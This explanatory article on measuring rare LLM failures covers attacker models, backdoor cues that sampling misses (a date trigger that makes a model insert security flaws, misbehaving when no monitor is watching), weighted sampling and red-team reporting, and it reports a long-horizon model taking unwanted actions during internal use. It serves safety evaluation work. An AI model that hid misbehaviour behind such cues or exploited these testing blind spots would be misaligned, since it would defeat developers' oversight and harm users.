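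Researchers can describe attackers with a probability distribution too, as long as they vary how capable the attackers are. The University of Washington's *How catastrophic is your LLM?* represents conversations as paths through a graph whose nodes are prompts and whose edges connect prompts with related meanings. Sampling prompts independently represents the least capable attacker and resembles an ordinary benchmark. The researchers then estimate the probability of harm for more capable attackers, which gives a separate probability for each assumption about the attacker rather than one failure rate. How well these probabilities describe real attackers depends on whether the graph contains the routes they would take.

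### A model that misbehaves only on a rare cue

A model might behave well in almost every conversation but badly when a particular cue appears. The cue could be a phrase planted in the training data, a date, or a situation such as finding a password while no monitor is running. Replaying real conversations makes a test harder for the model to recognize, but the test will still miss the bad behavior if those conversations don't contain the cue.

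If a cue occurs in one conversation in a million, a sample of 200,000 prefixes has an 18% chance of containing it. An audit that needs several examples to notice a new kind of misbehavior would almost certainly miss it. By the 3/N rule, the developer can still correctly claim that the failure rate is below one in 67,000, even though the model fails every time the cue appears.

The rule doesn't apply to a cue that can't occur in recorded traffic. Suppose a model begins to insert security flaws into code once the date in its instructions is later than January 1, 2028. Every prefix recorded before then has an earlier date, so no sample of them will show the problem. From January 2, every conversation will contain the cue. In Bishop and Povyakalo's terms, a class with no tests has gone from none of the model's use to all of it, so the tests support no limit on the probability of failure.

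Testers can add cues to real conversations. For example, they can replay 10,000 prefixes twice, once unchanged and once with the date moved forward two years, and compare the rates of misbehavior. Because everything else is the same, a difference in rates beyond chance suggests that the date affected the model's behavior. Such edits can reveal the test to the model, since a prefix dated 2028 may contain search results from 2026. A replay that offers the model an unusual temptation, such as an unguarded password, is even easier to recognize as a test.

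Testing a list of cues finds only those that someone thought to include. A tester can try a hundred dates, but a vocabulary of 10,000 words allows 10 quadrillion four-word phrases. Neither usage testing nor a list of cues gives much evidence that an attacker hasn't planted a secret phrase.

### Sampling suspicious conversations more often

When a rare failure occurs in recorded traffic, testers can find more examples by grading the conversations most likely to contain it. An OpenAI method for this, LASER (Logistic Augmented Sampling over Embeddings, Recursively), combines logistic classifiers with reasoning models to find the most useful data for safety evaluation. The name suggests a loop in which a reasoning model labels some conversations, a classifier learns from the labels which embeddings tend to accompany failures, and the classifier's predictions help determine which conversations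 to label next.

A sample chosen this way contains far more failures than real use does. To estimate the failure rate in real use, testers divide each failure by the probability that its conversation entered the sample, so a failure with a one in ten chance of selection counts as ten. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy‑Violating Content with ML‑Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes how Pinterest measures the share of daily views that go to content breaking a policy. Pinterest draws a random sample of views each day and uses machine learning to set the sampling weights, because violations are rare and human labels are expensive.

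Suppose a developer has ten million conversations, 1,000 of which contain a serious failure, and can grade only 20,000. A classifier flags the most suspicious 1%, which contain 800 of the failures. The developer grades 10,000 flagged conversations and 10,000 others. The flagged sample should contain 80 failures, which count as ten each and give the correct total of 800 for that group. The other 9.9 million conversations contain 200 failures, and there is an 82% chance that the sample includes none of them. The developer would then estimate 800 failures in all, which is 20% too low. If the sample includes one, it counts as 990, and the estimate jumps to about 1,790.

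The method therefore helps more when the classifier misses fewer failures. The table compares this example with other ways of choosing 20,000 conversations.

| Conversations graded | Expected failures found | Random sample of equal precision |
|---|---|---|
| 20,000 at random | 2 | 20,000 |
| Half from a 10% group with twice the usual failure rate | 2.7 | 13,000 |
| Half from a 1% group with 80% of the failures | 80 | 49,000 |
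| Half from a 1% group with 99% of the failures | 99 | 508,000 |

The second row is loosely based on a signal that OpenAI has tested. In conversations where the user's mood worsened, its models were roughly twice as likely to have broken the company's rules for model behavior. The 10% share is invented. A signal this weak is useful for finding examples to study, but giving half the budget to conversations it flags makes the estimated rate less precise than random sampling would. The sample in the third row finds 40 times as many failures as a random sample of the same size, but its estimate is only as precise as that of a random sample about two and a half times as large.

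A grader's false alarms can distort the estimate more than missed failures do. If the grader wrongly marks one harmless conversation in 10,000 as a failure, the developer should expect one false alarm among the unflagged conversations. That error counts as 990 failures and roughly doubles the estimate. People should therefore check every failure the grader reports in a group with a large weight.

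The correction fails completely if some conversations had no chance of selection, or if nobody knows what the chance was. This happens when reviewers choose cases by hand, or when a developer discards everything below a certain score to save money. It can also happen gradually over repeated searches, if testers look only where the last round found failures and so collect more examples of known problems and none of the others. Reserving part of the budget for a random sample prevents this.

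A new model may also fail in ways that a classifier trained on the old model's failures doesn't recognize. A similar problem has arisen in methods that estimate rare failure rates by sampling responses from a less safe version of a model and reweighting them. According to *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2026), reweighting was accurate for short expressions, which fail in only one way. It was sometimes far off for longer pieces of code, which fail in several ways that the less safe version doesn't always reproduce.

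### Reporting usage tests and adversarial tests together

A developer can publish the results of all these tests side by side, as long as each result is reported with its own denominator. The figures below are invented results for one assistant.

| Test | Result | Claim it supports |
|---|---|---|
| Replay of 300,000 random prefixes | 6 serious failures | About 2 serious failures per 100,000 replies in ordinary use (95% interval 0.7 to 4.4) |
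| 3,000 varied requests to delete important records | No failures | Fewer than one failure in 1,000 such requests |
| 20 specialists attack the model for 40 hours each | 3 succeed | About 15% of attackers with this skill and time would succeed (95% interval 3% to 38%) |
| 10,000 prefixes with each of ten added cues | No failures | For each listed cue, fewer than 3 failures in 10,000 conversations containing it |

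Adding up the failures and dividing by the number of tests would give a figure that describes no user and no attacker. A developer can combine the first and third kinds of result only by estimating how common attackers are. If a share *a* of conversations comes from attackers who succeed at a rate *s*, and the rest fail at a rate *r*, the overall rate is

(1 − a) · r + a · s

If r, the failure rate in ordinary conversations, is 2 per 100,000, one conversation in 1,000 comes from an attacker, and 5% of those conversations succeed as attacks, the overall failure rate is about 7 per 100,000. If a published attack raises the attackers' share to 1%, the overall rate becomes about 52 per 100,000. The random sample already includes any attackers in the traffic, so the developer has to remove them before calculating r to avoid counting them twice. Even then, the overall rate is a poor measure of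 harm, because a single attacker may need to succeed only once.

The specialists' result also depends on their hours, skills and access to the model, so a report should include these. A red team that finds nothing in an afternoon has tested much less than one that finds nothing in a month. After the developer fixes the three successful attacks, repeating them shows only whether the fixes worked. To claim better resistance, the developer needs new attempts from people who are free to change their methods.

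Some failures appear only when people use the model for real work. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) described limited internal use of a model trained for long tasks. The model's persistence gave it more opportunities to take unwanted actions, and employees saw kinds of failure that the tests before deployment had missed. OpenAI paused access, built new evaluations from the failures, began monitoring whole runs and gave users more control before restoring limited access. A developer who reports such a trial should state how many people took part, for how long and with what permissions, because a small, short or restricted trial may not expose rarer failures.
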